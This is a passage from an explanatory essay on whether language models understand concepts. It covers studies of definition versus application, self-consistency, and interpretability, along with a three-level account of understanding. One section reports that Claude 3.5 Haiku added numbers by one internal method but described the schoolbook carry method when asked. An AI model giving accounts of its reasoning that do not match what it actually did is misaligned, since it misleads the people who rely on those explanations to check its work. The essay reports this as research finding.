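This definition makes understanding entirely a matter of giving the right answers, so Block's machine could understand if its list were long enough. The study tests whether stating a correct definition is good evidence of reliable performance. Because it defines understanding by right answers, it is no objection to the view that understanding is reliable performance.

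Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, edit existing examples and generate new ones on request. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

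These were the error rates after a correct definition:

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification figures are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing would score 100%. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the results look worse than they are. But the post also halves the figures for generating and editing, which the paper hadn't doubled.

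The post's better objection is that nobody gave the test to people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than measurements. They also tried requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, and the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. This suggests that the definitions weren't simply too easy a test, but it doesn't show how people would do. The formal definition is also too strict for people, since a poet who once miscounted a syllable would not have the interpretation f*.

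A second test measured the models' consistency. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other. The two answers conflicted in 32% of cases for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in fewer than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. A consistent but mistaken idea of the concept can't explain these conflicts.

### Newer models

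The closest test on more recent models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), in which ten models judged their own outputs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 at recognising its own examples of a concept and 0.69 at recognising its own non-examples. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 and 0.74. GPT-4o's result in the earlier study would be 0.36 on this scale, although the concepts were different.

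A model with a firm misconception can give consistent answers that are wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified.

Other gaps between knowing and doing remain in 2026. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an item is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable items. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus judged 93% to 96% of items correctly in one type of task, but they scored 26 and 8 points lower, respectively, at listing. We can't tell from this result how large the gap would be if the models could reason first.

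In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but answered only 27.5% of questions correctly when it had to use that information to predict or judge the character's behaviour. In world-model terms, Llama could report the state but often couldn't work out what would follow from it. This gap isn't a fixed feature of language models, since it was at most 8.5 points on a second set of stories, and on a third set, one model did better at applying the information than at identifying it. Prompts that guided the models' reasoning also recovered part of the lost accuracy.

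### Adding one way and describing another

Asking a model to explain its method doesn't necessarily reveal that method. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a simplified, easier-to-follow copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku's network to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. According to Beckmann and Queloz's summary, one part of the network estimates that the answer is about 92, while other parts work out how it ends, including that the last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

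When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the tracing showed that the model had used a different one. The model probably learned to add by predicting the answers to sums and learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method.

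This doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition. Its own method is sound as long as the estimate is within five of the right answer, and people are often wrong about how they reached a conclusion too. But it is a problem for anyone who tests understanding by asking for reasons, because a model can give a good reason for an answer it reached in some other way.

### Three levels of understanding

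Beckmann and Queloz think we should ask which kinds of understanding a model has, instead of whether it understands. For them, understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | An internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Marie Curie was a physicist; the board in Othello |
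| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Addition on a circle |

Their "conceptual" level is much less demanding than a grasp of the reasons for an outcome. The evidence for it includes a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the pattern also affects what the model writes.

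A model's concepts may not be the ones we would choose. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,600 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle gives three examples of a rule that changes one coloured grid into another, followed by ten tests. In the models' activations, the puzzles grouped mainly by what happens to the objects, such as whether they are recoloured or moved. Two puzzles about moving objects could produce similar activations even if only one involved the inside of a shape. The models may also represent "inside" in a less prominent way that this analysis didn't detect.

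The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the tests right on average, but every model solved all ten tests in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen's errors had been independent and equally likely on every test, it would have solved all ten in only about 1% of the puzzles. So a model may well have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and not for others. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, which excludes the strongest commercial ones.

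The principled level comes closest to a compact causal model. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network for circular addition meets most of the conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It would still fail Avigad's tests, because it can't explain which part of its method matters or why the method works.

They also distinguish principles a model learned in training from those it can find when given a new problem. They describe language models as weak at finding principles this way, but their assessment doesn't include GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

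Their main reservation is that models mix the levels together. A model may contain a circuit that follows a principle, alongside memorised answers and shortcuts that compete with it. In studies they cite, models had a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but other parts of the network could override it when the content was implausible. The models were less likely to accept an argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits, though both arguments were valid.

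People are also more likely to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler, more general principle. Reasoning models might be able to do something similar by checking their work before they answer. Most of the circuits in the paper come from models that answer immediately, so they provide little evidence about whether reasoning models can do this.
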